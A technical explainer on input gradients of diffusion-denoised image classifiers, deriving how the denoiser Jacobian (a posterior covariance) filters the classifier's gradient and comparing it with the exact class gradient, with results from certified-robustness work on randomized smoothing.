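# Gradients through diffusion-denoised classifiers and what they inherit from the score model

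## What is a diffusion-denoised classifier, and which gradient is in question?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "tractor". The network is differentiable, so we can also compute how the log probability of a class would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. These numbers, one per pixel and colour channel, make up the input gradient. It has the same shape as the image, so we can display it as a picture. For an off-the-shelf classifier, meaning one trained on clean images and used unchanged, that picture usually looks like static.

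A diffusion-denoised classifier chains two networks. First, a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, removes random noise from the image in a single step. An off-the-shelf classifier then labels the result. The whole chain is differentiable, so it has a gradient with respect to the input image, and this gradient often shows recognisable image structure.

Researchers call such structure perceptual alignment. In *DiffAug*, Sastry, Dumpala and Oore (2023) apply the term to classifier gradients that are "semantically aligned with human perception". This definition is loose, and researchers mostly judge alignment by plotting the gradient and looking at it. Sastry and colleagues add noise to a photograph from ImageNet (a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes), compute the gradient, rescale its values to span the display range, and then stretch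 the contrast. This is reasonable for viewing but discards the size of the gradient. There is also no agreed threshold that separates aligned gradients from unaligned ones. Noise-trained and adversarially trained classifiers also tend to have aligned gradients, which is why people associate alignment with robustness.

### Noise, the score and the one-shot denoiser

Take a clean image x0 and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel:

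x = x0 + σε, where ε is standard normal noise.

At noise level σ, the noisy images have a probability density p_σ(x), which is the density of clean images convolved with a Gaussian. The score is the gradient of the log density with respect to the noisy image, s(x) = ∇ log p_σ(x). It is defined without class labels and points in the direction in which the log density rises fastest.

A noisy image does not determine its clean original, since many clean images could have produced it, some more plausibly than others. The one-shot denoiser estimates their average, E[x0 | x], and Tweedie's formula connects that average to the score:

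x̂ = E[x0 | x] = x + σ² s(x).

To prove the formula, we write p_σ(x) as the integral of p(x0) N(x; x0, σ²I) over all clean images x0 and differentiate with respect to x. Differentiating the Gaussian gives a factor of (x0 − x)/σ². Dividing by p_σ(x) turns the integral into an average over the clean images that could have produced x, so s(x) = (E[x0 | x] − x)/σ², and rearranging gives the formula. As a check, if clean pixel values were Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ², the score would be −x/(τ² + σ²) and the denoised image would be xτ²/(τ² + σ²). The denoiser would therefore pull the image towards the mean, more strongly as the noise grew.

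The formula is exact for the exact score, which a trained network only approximates. The approximation is sensible because diffusion models learn by minimising squared error, and the function with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional mean. A denoiser trained with some other objective may clean images well and still not give the score.

### Matching σ to a diffusion timestep

Many diffusion models do not add noise in the simple way above. They shrink the image at the same time:

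x_t = √ᾱ_t x0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε,

where the timestep t indexes a fixed schedule and ᾱ_t falls from near 1 to near 0 as t grows. Dividing by √ᾱ_t recovers the clean image plus noise with standard deviation √((1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t), and therefore

σ² = (1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t, or equivalently ᾱ_t = 1/(1 + σ²).

To denoise an image with σ = 0.5 on the diffusion model's pixel scale, one finds the timestep with ᾱ_t = 0.8, multiplies the noisy image by √0.8 ≈ 0.894 and runs the network once. Timesteps are whole numbers, so in practice one uses the closest match, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) explains. Diffusion models commonly use pixel values from −1 to 1, while robustness papers use 0 to 1, so the same noise has twice the σ on the diffusion model's scale.

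Most of these networks output an estimate ε̂ of the noise rather than the image. The denoised image is (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε̂)/√ᾱ_t, which simplifies to x − σε̂. Comparing this with Tweedie's formula gives s(x) = −ε̂/σ. The score is therefore the predicted noise, negated and rescaled, and at low or moderate noise levels it looks like noise when plotted. This matters when judging claims that the score makes gradients look like images.

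### From a custom denoiser to a ready-made one

The chain comes from work on adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has changed slightly in order to flip the classifier's label. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, gives a provable defence. From any base classifier it builds a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that the base classifier picks most often across noisy copies x0 + σε of the input. If the top class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the smoothed classifier's label cannot change within a distance

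R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and distance means L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and for which R is at least that large. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from thousands of noisy copies per image, and the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty, a limitation that *LipNeXt* (2026) stresses.

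The theorem covers any base classifier, but it is nearly useless for an off-the-shelf one, whose predictions become inaccurate on noisy images. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) certified only 4% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 with a ResNet-50, a common convolutional classifier. They then put a denoiser in front of the fixed classifier, training a separate denoiser for each noise level. This raised certified accuracy to 33%, or 31% when they treated the classifier as a black box.

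They trained the denoiser with two objectives, plain squared error and what they call the stability objective, which penalises the denoiser when the classifier's prediction on the denoised image differs from the label it gives the clean original. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, the stability objective gave better certificates when they had access to the classifier's internals. But training this way also fits the denoiser to the classifier, so Tweedie's formula no longer describes the denoiser.

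Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, dropped the custom training. They joined a published ImageNet diffusion model, which has 552 million parameters and uses no class labels, to BEiT, a published classifier with 305 million parameters, without changing the weights of either. The chain certified 71.1% of 1,000 ImageNet test images at radius 0.5, where the best earlier method of any kind had reached 57%. At the noise level used for this result, σ = 0.25, and with p_B taken as 1 − p_A, certifying an image at radius 0.5 requires the classifier to give the right label on about 97.7% of its noisy copies after denoising. The advantage disappears at large radii. At radius 3 the chain certified 13.1%, well below the best specially trained models.

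Part of the gain seems to come from how diffusion models are trained. Carlini and colleagues trained several denoisers on CIFAR-10 and tested an off-the-shelf classifier on their outputs at σ = 0.5. The classifier reached 72.3% accuracy with a denoiser trained across the full range of noise levels, compared with 60.1% with one trained only at σ = 0.5.

The 71% figure dates from 2022, and certified accuracy at this radius has risen since, though not enormously. *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reached 77.8% with the same two networks by denoising in ten random steps, repeating that 40 times and taking a majority vote. Its rerun of the one-shot method gave 74.0%, so some of DensePure's gain over 71.1% probably reflects differences in evaluation. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, combined denoising and classification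 in one network and report beating the one-shot chain by 5.3% on average across radii, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation at inference. Hedayatnia and colleagues report a further gain from retraining the classifier on badly denoised images.

Other recent methods have different aims and score lower at radius 0.5. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses the noise level separately for each image so that one system serves both small and large radii, and certifies 60.6% of images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) uses no denoiser and certifies 58.2%. It replaces the noisy copies with a linear approximation of the network, which cuts the time per image from about two minutes to 11 seconds. As of late 2026, certified accuracy at this radius seems to be in the low to mid seventies for one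 denoising pass with unmodified networks, and in the high seventies for repeated denoising, which takes more compute.

### Why denoise in one step?

To generate an image, a diffusion model estimates the clean image, mixes that estimate with the current image and some fresh noise to get a slightly less noisy image, and repeats this hundreds of times or more. Carlini and colleagues stop after the first estimate.

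One reason is that off-the-shelf classifiers labeled one-shot images more accurately than fully denoised ones. The suggested explanation is that the noisy image contains all the available information about x0, and every later step adds new noise that can only destroy some of it, so the model has to invent detail. In the paper's examples at σ = 1, the one-shot images are blurry but mostly faithful, while the fully denoised images are sharp and sometimes show a different object. The other reason is speed, since one pass replaces hundreds, and certification repeats the procedure 10,000 times for each ImageNet image.

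The accuracy argument against taking many denoising steps applies only to samplers that add fresh noise along the way. In the same paper, a deterministic sampler, which takes many steps but adds no fresh noise, beat one-shot denoising on CIFAR-10. With a convolutional classifier at σ = 0.5, accuracy was 73.0% against 64.0%; with a transformer the gap was smaller, at 73.1% against 71.6%. One-shot denoising is still attractive for studying gradients, because the denoiser is a single function with a known relation to the score, and one can differentiate it analytically.

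### Three gradients

D(x) denotes the denoised image, and p(y | ·) denotes the probability that the off-the-shelf classifier assigns to class y. "The gradient" of this system can refer to at least three different quantities.

The classifier's gradient at the denoised image is ∇ log p(y | x̂), taken with respect to x̂ and evaluated at x̂ = D(x). The denoiser only determines where the gradient is evaluated, and in code, cutting the computation graph between the two networks gives this gradient. The location still matters because the classifier is working on images somewhat unlike those in its training set. Hedayatnia and colleagues point out that the denoised image equals x0 + σ(ε − ε̂), the clean image plus the scaled error in the noise estimate, and on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images they found that its distance from the original grows with σ.

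The chain's gradient at a noisy image x is ∇ₓ log p(y | D(x)). By the chain rule, it equals the transpose of the denoiser Jacobian J times the classifier's gradient at the denoised image x̂ = D(x). J is the matrix of derivatives of the denoised image with respect to the noisy one. Computing this gradient requires backpropagating through both the diffusion model and the classifier. Sastry and colleagues plot this gradient.

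The smoothed classifier's gradient belongs to a function of the clean image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) defines the smoothed class probability as the probability, over noise draws, that the base classifier returns class y. A hard label has zero gradient almost everywhere, so in practice one averages class probabilities instead of votes. The noise does not depend on the image, which allows the gradient to move inside the average:

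∇ E[p(y | D(x0 + σε))] = E[∇ p(y | D(x0 + σε))].

Averaging the chain's gradient over many noise draws gives the gradient of a smoothed probability. The common practice of averaging gradients of log p instead gives the gradient of the average log probability, a related but different function.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier and guarantees nothing about the chain's gradient at a single noisy image, although certified accuracy prompted Sastry and colleagues to study that gradient. Averaging over noise also smooths the gradient of any classifier, with or without a denoiser, so a smooth averaged gradient would be weak evidence that the denoiser made it smooth. The rest of this report mainly concerns the chain's gradient at one noisy image.

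### The claim to be tested

Sastry and colleagues found that the chain's gradients are perceptually aligned. They attribute this to multiplication by the denoiser Jacobian, which they then analyse through the score. Their evidence is a set of pictures, and the example in the main text comes from a transformer they had trained on denoised images, so it is not quite an off-the-shelf classifier. Because the score appears explicitly in x̂ = x + σ² s(x), it is easy to shorten their explanation to "the chain's gradients are perceptually aligned because the denoiser supplies the score." This version makes an empirical claim, that the alignment arises as the gradient passes back through the denoiser, and a mathematical one, that the gradient picks up the score there.

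## What does the denoiser do to the classifier's gradient?

The mathematical claim is the easier one to check, because the chain's gradient has an exact formula. Let g stand for the classifier's gradient at the denoised image, ∇ log p(y | x̂). In this notation, the chain-rule formula from the previous section is

∇ₓ log p(y | D(x)) = Jᵀg.

The entry of J in row i and column j is the change in denoised pixel i per unit change in noisy pixel j. For each noisy pixel, multiplying g by Jᵀ adds up that pixel's effects on all the denoised pixels, weighting each effect by how strongly the denoised pixel changes the log probability. The denoiser affects the gradient only through this matrix and through the point at which we evaluate g.

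### The Jacobian is a covariance matrix

The quickest way to find J is to differentiate Tweedie's formula, x̂ = x + σ² s(x), with respect to x:

J = I + σ² ∇² log p_σ(x).

Here I is the identity matrix and ∇² log p_σ(x) is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the log density. It is also the Jacobian of the score. The order of differentiation does not affect second derivatives, so the Hessian and J are both symmetric.

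A second derivation starts from the posterior, the distribution of clean images given the noisy one. By Bayes' rule, p(x0 | x) = p(x0) N(x; x0, σ²I) / p_σ(x). Taking logs and differentiating with respect to x gives

∇ₓ log p(x0 | x) = (x0 − x)/σ² − s(x) = (x0 − x̂)/σ²,

where the last step uses s(x) = (x̂ − x)/σ². In words, nudging the noisy image in some direction makes clean images on that side of the average more probable and those on the other side less probable. The denoised image is the average ∫ x0 p(x0 | x) dx0, and only the weights p(x0 | x) depend on x. Therefore

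J = ∫ x0 [∇ₓ p(x0 | x)]ᵀ dx0 = E[x0 (x0 − x̂)ᵀ | x]/σ² = Cov[x0 | x]/σ².

The last equality holds because x0 − x̂ averages to zero, so replacing the first x0 by x0 − x̂ changes nothing. Putting the two results together,

J = I + σ² ∇² log p_σ(x) = Cov[x0 | x]/σ².

Sastry and colleagues prove the covariance form as Theorem 4.1 of *DiffAug*. The second derivation above follows Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*. Manor and Michaeli (2023), in *On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising*, trace the relation itself to a 2011 paper by Rémi Gribonval. If the diffusion model also shrinks the image, a constant factor multiplies the covariance, which changes the gradient's length but not its direction.

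### The gradient gets the derivative of the score

Substituting the Hessian form into the chain rule gives

Jᵀg = g + σ² [∇² log p_σ(x)] g.

The second term is σ² times the rate at which the score changes as x moves in the direction g. The chain's gradient therefore contains the derivative of the score. The score itself is not added to the gradient and only determines x̂, the point at which we evaluate g.

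The denoiser's Jacobian J multiplies the classifier's gradient g, and the score is not added to it. If a classifier gave every image the same probabilities, g would be zero everywhere, and so would the chain's gradient, however large the score was. If the denoiser added the score, this classifier would still produce a gradient pointing towards likelier images. The same score term would also appear in the gradients for "goldfish" and "tractor". J is the same for both classes, but it multiplies a different g for each. A sampler that uses classifier guidance does add a score to a classifier's gradient, but in a separate step outside the chain.

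So "the denoiser supplies the score" is correct about the denoised image but wrong as a description of the gradient.

### How J filters the gradient

Because J is a covariance matrix divided by σ², it has perpendicular eigenvectors e_k, each with an eigenvalue λ_k that is zero or positive. We can write the chain's gradient in terms of them:

Jᵀg = Σ λ_k (e_k · g) e_k.

Each eigenvector is an image-sized pattern, and λ_k is the variance of the plausible clean images along that pattern, in units of σ². The denoiser splits the classifier's gradient into components along these patterns and rescales each one by λ_k. This shrinks the components along which the plausible clean images are alike and keeps the rest.

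A two-dimensional example shows how strong this can be. Suppose clean "images" have two coordinates, drawn independently from Gaussians with mean zero and variances 4 and 0.01. Nearly all the variation is along the first coordinate, which we call the data direction. We then add noise with σ² = 1. For Gaussian data with variance τ², the posterior variance is τ²σ²/(τ² + σ²), which comes to 0.8 and 0.0099, so J = diag(0.8, 0.0099). The Hessian form gives the same J, since the noisy data have variances 5 and 1.01, the second derivatives of the log density are −0.2 and −0.9901, and adding 1 to each gives 0.8 and 0.0099.

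Now take a classifier gradient of (1, 5), which points mostly along the direction where the data barely vary. This is an exaggerated but plausible example of an off-the-shelf classifier, since training on clean images does little to make it insensitive to changes that those images never contain. The filtered gradient is (0.8, 0.05), which is about 3.5° from the data direction, compared with 79° for the original. The table repeats the calculation at other noise levels.

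| σ² | J | Filtered gradient | Angle from the data direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | diag(0.998, 0.5) | (0.998, 2.5) | 68° |
| 1 | diag(0.8, 0.0099) | (0.8, 0.05) | 3.5° |
| 100 | diag(0.038, 0.0001) | (0.038, 0.0005) | 0.7° |

At σ² = 1, the denoiser reduced the gradient's component along the data direction from 1 to 0.8. The gradient changed direction because the denoiser removed almost all of its other components, which cut its length from 5.1 to 0.8. An image of the gradient rescaled to the full display range would hide this drop in length.

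In the example, J is also the same at the origin and at (10, 0), although the score is zero at the first point and (−2, 0) at the second. J is constant only for Gaussian data. Manor and Michaeli prove that the derivative of the posterior covariance with respect to the noisy image is the posterior's third central moment divided by σ², so J changes with the noisy image wherever the posterior is skewed.

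An eigenvalue of J can also exceed 1, in which case the denoiser amplifies the gradient in that direction. Suppose only two clean images are possible, equally likely and 4σ apart, and the noisy image is halfway between them. The posterior variance along the line joining them is (2σ)² = 4σ², so J multiplies the gradient by 4 along that line. The noisy image lies in a dip between two peaks of the density, where the log density curves upwards. Manor and Michaeli found a posterior with this shape for a noisy handwritten digit. Along its third principal component, the estimated distribution of clean images had one peak at a 4 and another at a 9. A digit classifier has to detect changes along that component, so in such cases the denoiser may strengthen the useful part of the gradient as well as removing the rest. Even with a perfect J, the result is not the exact class gradient, because g still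 comes from a classifier applied to an averaged image.

In an actual network the filtering works by cancellation. When the network predicts the noise, x̂ = x − σε̂ and therefore

Jᵀg = g − σ (∂ε̂/∂x)ᵀ g.

The first term passes the classifier's whole gradient through, so the second term has to cancel the unwanted part. In the example with σ² = 1, the second coordinate is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05. If the network's derivative were 2% too small there, the remainder would be about 0.15, three times as large. Suppressing the unwanted part well therefore requires accurate derivatives, which a low error in the denoised image does not guarantee.

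### Very small and very large noise

As the noise shrinks, the limit of J depends on whether the data fill the whole space. In the two-variance example they do, so J approaches the identity and the filter disappears. The first row of the table shows J partway to this limit. If the second variance is exactly zero, the second eigenvalue is zero at every noise level, and J approaches diag(1, 0), a projection that keeps the component along the data and removes the component perpendicular to them.

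Natural images may be closer to the second situation. Researchers often assume that these images lie near a data manifold, a set with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. The tangent directions at an image are the small changes that keep it on the manifold, such as moving an object slightly or dimming the light.

Chung, Sim and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems using Manifold Constraints*, proved a result about these directions while studying how to reconstruct images from partial measurements, for example by filling in a missing region. At each sampling step, they compared the one-shot denoised image with the measurements and differentiated the squared mismatch with respect to the noisy image. This gradient also has the form Jᵀg, with g now coming from the mismatch. They assumed that the manifold is exactly flat around each data point, that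 its dimension l is much smaller than the number of pixel values n, and that the data are uniformly distributed on it. If the learned score is also exact, the gradient term keeps the sampling path on the plane tangent to the manifold.

The covariance identity shows this for a noisy image near a flat, uniformly populated plane. The plausible clean images form a Gaussian cloud centred on the nearest point of the plane, with variance σ² in every tangent direction and none across the plane. Dividing the covariance by σ² gives a matrix with eigenvalue 1 along the plane and 0 across it, which is the projection onto the tangent directions. The argument ignores the edges of the flat region, so σ has to be small compared with the region's size.

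The gradient at the noisy image lies along the manifold, even though the image is far from it. Chung and colleagues show that noisy images concentrate at a distance of about σ√(n − l) from the manifold, where n is the number of pixel values and l is the manifold's dimension. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so at σ = 0.5 the distance is nearly 28 if l is small.

These assumptions are strong. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that local flatness goes beyond the usual manifold hypothesis and may limit where the theory applies in practice. On a curved manifold, the optimal denoiser is still approximately a projection when σ is much smaller than the radius of curvature, as Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) explain in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*. Real photographs also contain sensor noise and rounding, which give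 the manifold some thickness, so the approximation presumably holds only when σ is larger than that thickness and smaller than the radius of curvature.

At the other extreme, heavy noise makes the noisy image uninformative. The likelihood N(x; x0, σ²I) becomes almost equal for all clean images, the posterior approaches the distribution of the whole dataset, and

J ≈ Cov[x0]/σ².

When the noise level σ is large, the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/σ², and the filter that the denoiser applies to it no longer depends on the particular image. This filter gives the most weight to the patterns along which the dataset as a whole varies most. For photographs, these are smooth patterns such as overall brightness.

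This limit requires σ to be large compared with the distance between clean images, so that the noisy image no longer helps tell them apart. If CIFAR-10 pixel values were independent with a standard deviation of 0.5, two images would typically be about 39 apart, whereas certification experiments usually use σ between 0.25 and 1. As σ increases toward this limit, the posterior gradually includes less similar images. Sastry and colleagues show a photograph of a dog for which some denoised versions at high noise look more like buildings. At such noise levels, the directions that J keeps can include changes from one kind of object to another.

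### What trained denoisers' Jacobians look like

The filter explains recognisable gradients only if the patterns J keeps are themselves recognisable. Sastry and colleagues computed the full 3,072 × 3,072 Jacobian for several CIFAR-10 images and decomposed it into its principal patterns. They judged the patterns perceptually aligned, again by eye and after rescaling for display. For a 256 × 256 colour image the matrix would have nearly 39 billion entries, so other groups compute only the leading eigenvectors. They start from random vectors and repeatedly multiply them by J, estimating each product from how the denoiser's output changes when its input changes slightly.

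Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained denoisers on 100,000 face images at 80 × 80 pixels. At σ = 0.15 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, the eigenvectors are waves that run along the outlines of the face and ripple across its smooth areas. The waves get finer as the eigenvalues fall. The researchers call this set of patterns a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. The patterns are harmonic because they oscillate, and geometry-adaptive because they follow the contours of the particular image. A gradient that passes through this filter keeps broad patterns fitted to the face and loses most of the pixel-level noise.

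These networks contain no additive constants, so the denoised image is exactly x̂ = Jx. The matrix that denoises the image is therefore, up to a transpose, the matrix that filters the gradient. In effect, the denoiser filters the classifier's gradient as if it were another noisy version of the same image. The large diffusion models used in certification do contain additive constants, so for them this is only an analogy, but it is probably the best intuition for why the denoiser turns a gradient that looks like static into one that shows contours.

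It is less clear how much of this structure comes from the image distribution and how much from the network. As evidence for the distribution's role, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two networks on sets of 100,000 faces with no images in common, and the two learned nearly the same denoising function. With very small training sets, the networks memorised their images instead. In the extreme case of a dataset with one image, an ideal denoiser always returns that image, so J is zero and the gradient through the chain is also zero.

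But the same paper also shows that the network adds patterns the data do not call for. The training set was 100,000 pictures of disks that varied in only five ways: horizontal and vertical position, size, and the brightness of the disk and of the background. At low noise, J should therefore have five eigenvalues that matter, with the rest close to zero. The network found the five correct directions but also kept extra waves along the disk's edge and across the background. The number of extra patterns grew as the noise fell, so the network departed from the projection result in the low-noise regime that the result describes. Some of the contour-like structure in a filtered gradient may therefore come from the architecture's preference for such waves rather than from the image distribution.

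Manor and Michaeli found patterns that are easier to describe. They used a denoiser from a diffusion model trained on faces and added noise with σ = 122, evidently on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, which is about three times the noise in the face example above. Moving the denoised face along individual eigenvectors changed the colour of a moustache, the thickness of the lips or how far the mouth was open. Different eigenvectors usually affected different parts of the face. The heavier noise is a likely reason these patterns differ from the wave patterns, since it leaves whole features undetermined, but the two papers also used different networks.

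Measuring J can reveal differences between models that denoising accuracy does not. Graikos and colleagues compared three ImageNet generators from the SiT family of transformers: a small model, a much larger one, and the larger one trained with an additional objective called REPA. They computed the ten largest eigenvalues of J for 100 validation images at each of 19 noise levels. Both the eigenvalues and the quality of the generated images were lowest for the small model and highest for the REPA model. The models' denoising errors were too similar to rank them.

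They then tested whether larger eigenvalues improve generation or only accompany it, by training small models with a term that enlarges J along its leading directions. They measured quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. The added term lowered FID from 59.8 to 54.4, and to 52.4 when they also suppressed J's response to random perturbations. Doubling the target for the eigenvalues without that suppression gave only 56.8. So better generation seems to go with a J that passes its leading directions strongly and blocks the others.

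Two denoisers can clean images about equally well and still filter gradients differently. The exact denoiser for a given dataset and noise level has only one Jacobian, so at least two of the three SiT models must have had the wrong one. However, SiT models work on a compressed representation of the image instead of its pixels, so the same ranking may not hold for the pixel-based denoisers in the chain.

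### Why learned Jacobians are only roughly symmetric

The covariance identity requires the exact score. A trained network outputs one number per pixel, and an ordinary architecture doesn't force those numbers to be the partial derivatives of a single function. Training penalises errors in the output but not in its derivatives. With the exact score, noisy pixel j would affect denoised pixel i as much as noisy pixel i affects denoised pixel j, but in a trained network the two effects are only approximately equal.

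*Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) notes that a smooth vector field is the gradient of some function if its Jacobian is symmetric everywhere. The converse also holds. The denoiser's Jacobian J is symmetric exactly when the score's is, and *Conservative Flows* (2026) uses this fact in training. If J is asymmetric, then the learned score is not the gradient of any log density, and no distribution of clean images has σ²J as its posterior covariance.

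*On Investigating the Conservative Property of Score-Based Generative Models* (2022) measures the asymmetry of J by splitting it into a symmetric part, (J + Jᵀ)/2, and a skew part, (J − Jᵀ)/2, and reporting the skew part's share of the sum of squared entries. The share is 0 for a symmetric matrix and 1 for a purely skew one. *Matrix-Free Least Squares Solvers* (2025) reports shares of about 0.004, 0.019 and 0.034 for unconstrained networks on two-dimensional toy datasets. *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories* (2026) also finds a small but clearly nonzero share.

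The evidence for images is mixed. Kadkhodaie and colleagues treat their networks' Jacobians as approximately symmetric, based on earlier measurements of similar networks. But Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2024), in *Fast constrained sampling in pre-trained diffusion models*, found that J and Jᵀ differ noticeably in Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that also works on compressed images. For single pixels in the denoised output, they mapped which parts of the input each matrix would change. The maps from J followed object shapes and long-range connections better than the maps from Jᵀ. Backpropagation uses Jᵀ, so if pixel-based denoisers behave the same way, the chain's gradient has less structure than pictures of J's eigenvectors suggest.

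A small asymmetry in J can matter a lot when the classifier's gradient lies mostly in directions that J should suppress. In the two-variance example, changing one of the zero entries of J to 0.1 makes the first denoised coordinate depend slightly on the second noisy one. The skew share is then under 0.01. If J were symmetric, multiplying the gradient (1, 5) by J or by Jᵀ would give the same result. Instead, J gives (1.3, 0.05), about 2° from the data direction, and Jᵀ gives (0.8, 0.15), about 11° from it. The first component is over 60% larger with J than with Jᵀ.

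Even when J is asymmetric, Jᵀg is still the exact gradient of the chain as built, so an attacker or sampler that takes a small step using it will get the predicted change in log probability. But the gradient can no longer be interpreted as a covariance matrix times g. The eigenvectors of J need not be perpendicular, so J is properly described by its singular vectors, which come in two sets, patterns in the denoised output and patterns in the noisy input. Only the input patterns can appear in the chain's gradient. Sastry and colleagues plotted both sets, whereas the methods of Manor and Michaeli and of the 2026 paper by Graikos and colleagues multiply only by J and so do not isolate the input patterns.

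Learned Jacobians can also have negative eigenvalues, which a covariance matrix cannot. With the exact denoiser, whose Jacobian is J, the chain's gradient is never more than 90° from the classifier's own gradient g, because gᵀJg is a variance divided by σ² and cannot be negative. This is not guaranteed for a trained denoiser, which might reverse the classifier's gradient along some patterns instead of shrinking it.

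*Conservative Flows* trains for symmetry by penalising asymmetry in the denoiser's Jacobian, which is numerically more stable than penalising it in the score's Jacobian. But a symmetric Jacobian can still be wrong, because the gradient of an inaccurate log density also has a symmetric Jacobian. On the spiral dataset in *Matrix-Free Least Squares Solvers*, a method designed to enforce symmetry cut the skew share from 0.034 to 0.001, but the score error was about the same (1.63, compared with 1.57 for the unconstrained network).

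## Is the result the true gradient of the class probability?

The result is usually not the true gradient, even with a perfect denoiser. The chain passes a single averaged image to its classifier, while the true class probability depends on every clean image that could have produced the noisy one.

In this section, p(y | x) is the true probability that the noisy image x came from a clean image of class y, and c is the off-the-shelf classifier's probability for class y. So c(x0) is that probability at a clean image x0, and c(x̂) is the output of the chain.

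### The exact class gradient

By Bayes' rule, p(y | x) = p_σ(x | y) p(y) / p_σ(x), where p_σ(x | y) is the density of noisy images of class y. We take logs and differentiate with respect to x. The class frequency p(y) does not depend on x, so it drops out:

∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p_σ(x | y) − ∇ log p_σ(x).

This is the class-conditional score minus the unconditional score. Tweedie's formula holds for the images of one class just as it does for all images, so the class-conditional score is (E[x0 | x, y] − x)/σ². When we subtract the unconditional score, x cancels:

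∇ log p(y | x) = (E[x0 | x, y] − E[x0 | x])/σ².

Suppose a noisy image could show either a goldfish or an orange. The denoised image is a blurry orange blob, but a denoiser also given the label "goldfish" would add fins and an eye. The exact class gradient for "goldfish" is the image denoised with the label minus the image denoised without it, divided by σ². Thiry and Guth (2024) derive this formula in *Classification-Denoising Networks* and use it to interpret adversarial gradients as the details that a denoiser recovers from a very slightly noisy image when given the class.

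So the exact class gradient contains two scores, but a diffusion model trained without labels provides only the unconditional one. "The denoiser supplies the score" may sound right partly because the gradient does contain scores.

### Averaging the classifier or averaging the image

The added noise carries no information about the label beyond what the clean image already determines. The true probability at a noisy image is therefore an average over the plausible clean images:

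p(y | x) = E[p(y | x0) | x].

Suppose the off-the-shelf classifier is perfect on clean images, so that c(x0) = p(y | x0). The exact probability is then E[c(x0) | x], whereas the chain computes c(E[x0 | x]) = c(x̂). The difference between the two is the Jensen gap, named after Jensen's inequality, which compares the average of a curved function with the function of the average. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same contrast in samplers that steer a diffusion model with networks trained on clean images, since these samplers also move the expectation inside the network.

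To differentiate the exact version, recall from the previous section that ∇ₓ log p(x0 | x) = (x0 − x̂)/σ². Only the weights p(x0 | x) depend on x, so

∇ E[c(x0) | x] = E[c(x0)(x0 − x̂) | x]/σ² = Cov(x0, c(x0) | x)/σ².

This is a special case of a theorem in *A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise* (Dytso, Poor and Shamai, 2021). For any quantity U that depends on the noisy observation only through the clean signal, the Jacobian of the conditional mean of U is the covariance between U and the clean signal, divided by the noise variance. Setting U = x0 gives the denoiser Jacobian, and setting U = c(x0) gives the formula above.

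The chain's version follows from the chain rule and the covariance form of J:

∇ c(x̂) = Cov[x0 | x] ∇c(x̂)/σ².

The exact formula doesn't contain the classifier's derivative. For each pixel, it measures whether the plausible clean images with a higher class probability also tend to be brighter there. The chain instead extrapolates the classifier's slope at one image, x̂, linearly to all the others. We can see this by replacing c with its tangent at x̂, c(x̂) + ∇c(x̂)·(x0 − x̂), whose covariance with x0 is exactly Cov[x0 | x]∇c(x̂).

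The two gradients therefore agree when c is affine, meaning a constant plus a linear function of the pixels. This is a strong condition because c is the probability itself, so even a linear classifier fails it once a sigmoid or softmax turns its outputs into probabilities. In practice, c only needs to be close to affine across the plausible clean images. This is more likely when the noise is low and those images are nearly alike.

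For log probabilities, we divide the exact gradient by E[c(x0) | x] and the chain's gradient by c(x̂). Both divisors are positive, so the gradients change length but not direction. For a perfect classifier, conditioning on the label reweights each plausible clean image by c(x0)/E[c(x0) | x]. The reweighted average minus x̂ is the difference of denoisers. It equals Cov(x0, c(x0) | x)/E[c(x0) | x], which is σ² times the exact gradient of the log probability.

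### What the chain gets right

Along an eigenvector e_k of J with eigenvalue λ_k, the plausible clean images have standard deviation σ√λ_k, and a covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The component of ∇E[c(x0) | x] along e_k is therefore at most

√λ_k · sd(c(x0) | x)/σ,

where sd is the standard deviation of the classifier's output over the plausible clean images. If those images do not vary along e_k, this bound is zero, and so is the chain's component. An ideal denoiser is thus right to block such directions, because the exact gradient contains nothing there either. This is probably the best argument that the structure it gives the gradient is more than a cosmetic effect. It doesn't guarantee the right mixture of the directions that remain.

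If the posterior is Gaussian, as it is when the data are Gaussian, we can say more. Integration by parts then gives Cov(x0, c(x0) | x) = Cov[x0 | x] E[∇c(x0) | x], and the exact gradient becomes

∇ E[c(x0) | x] = J E[∇c(x0) | x].

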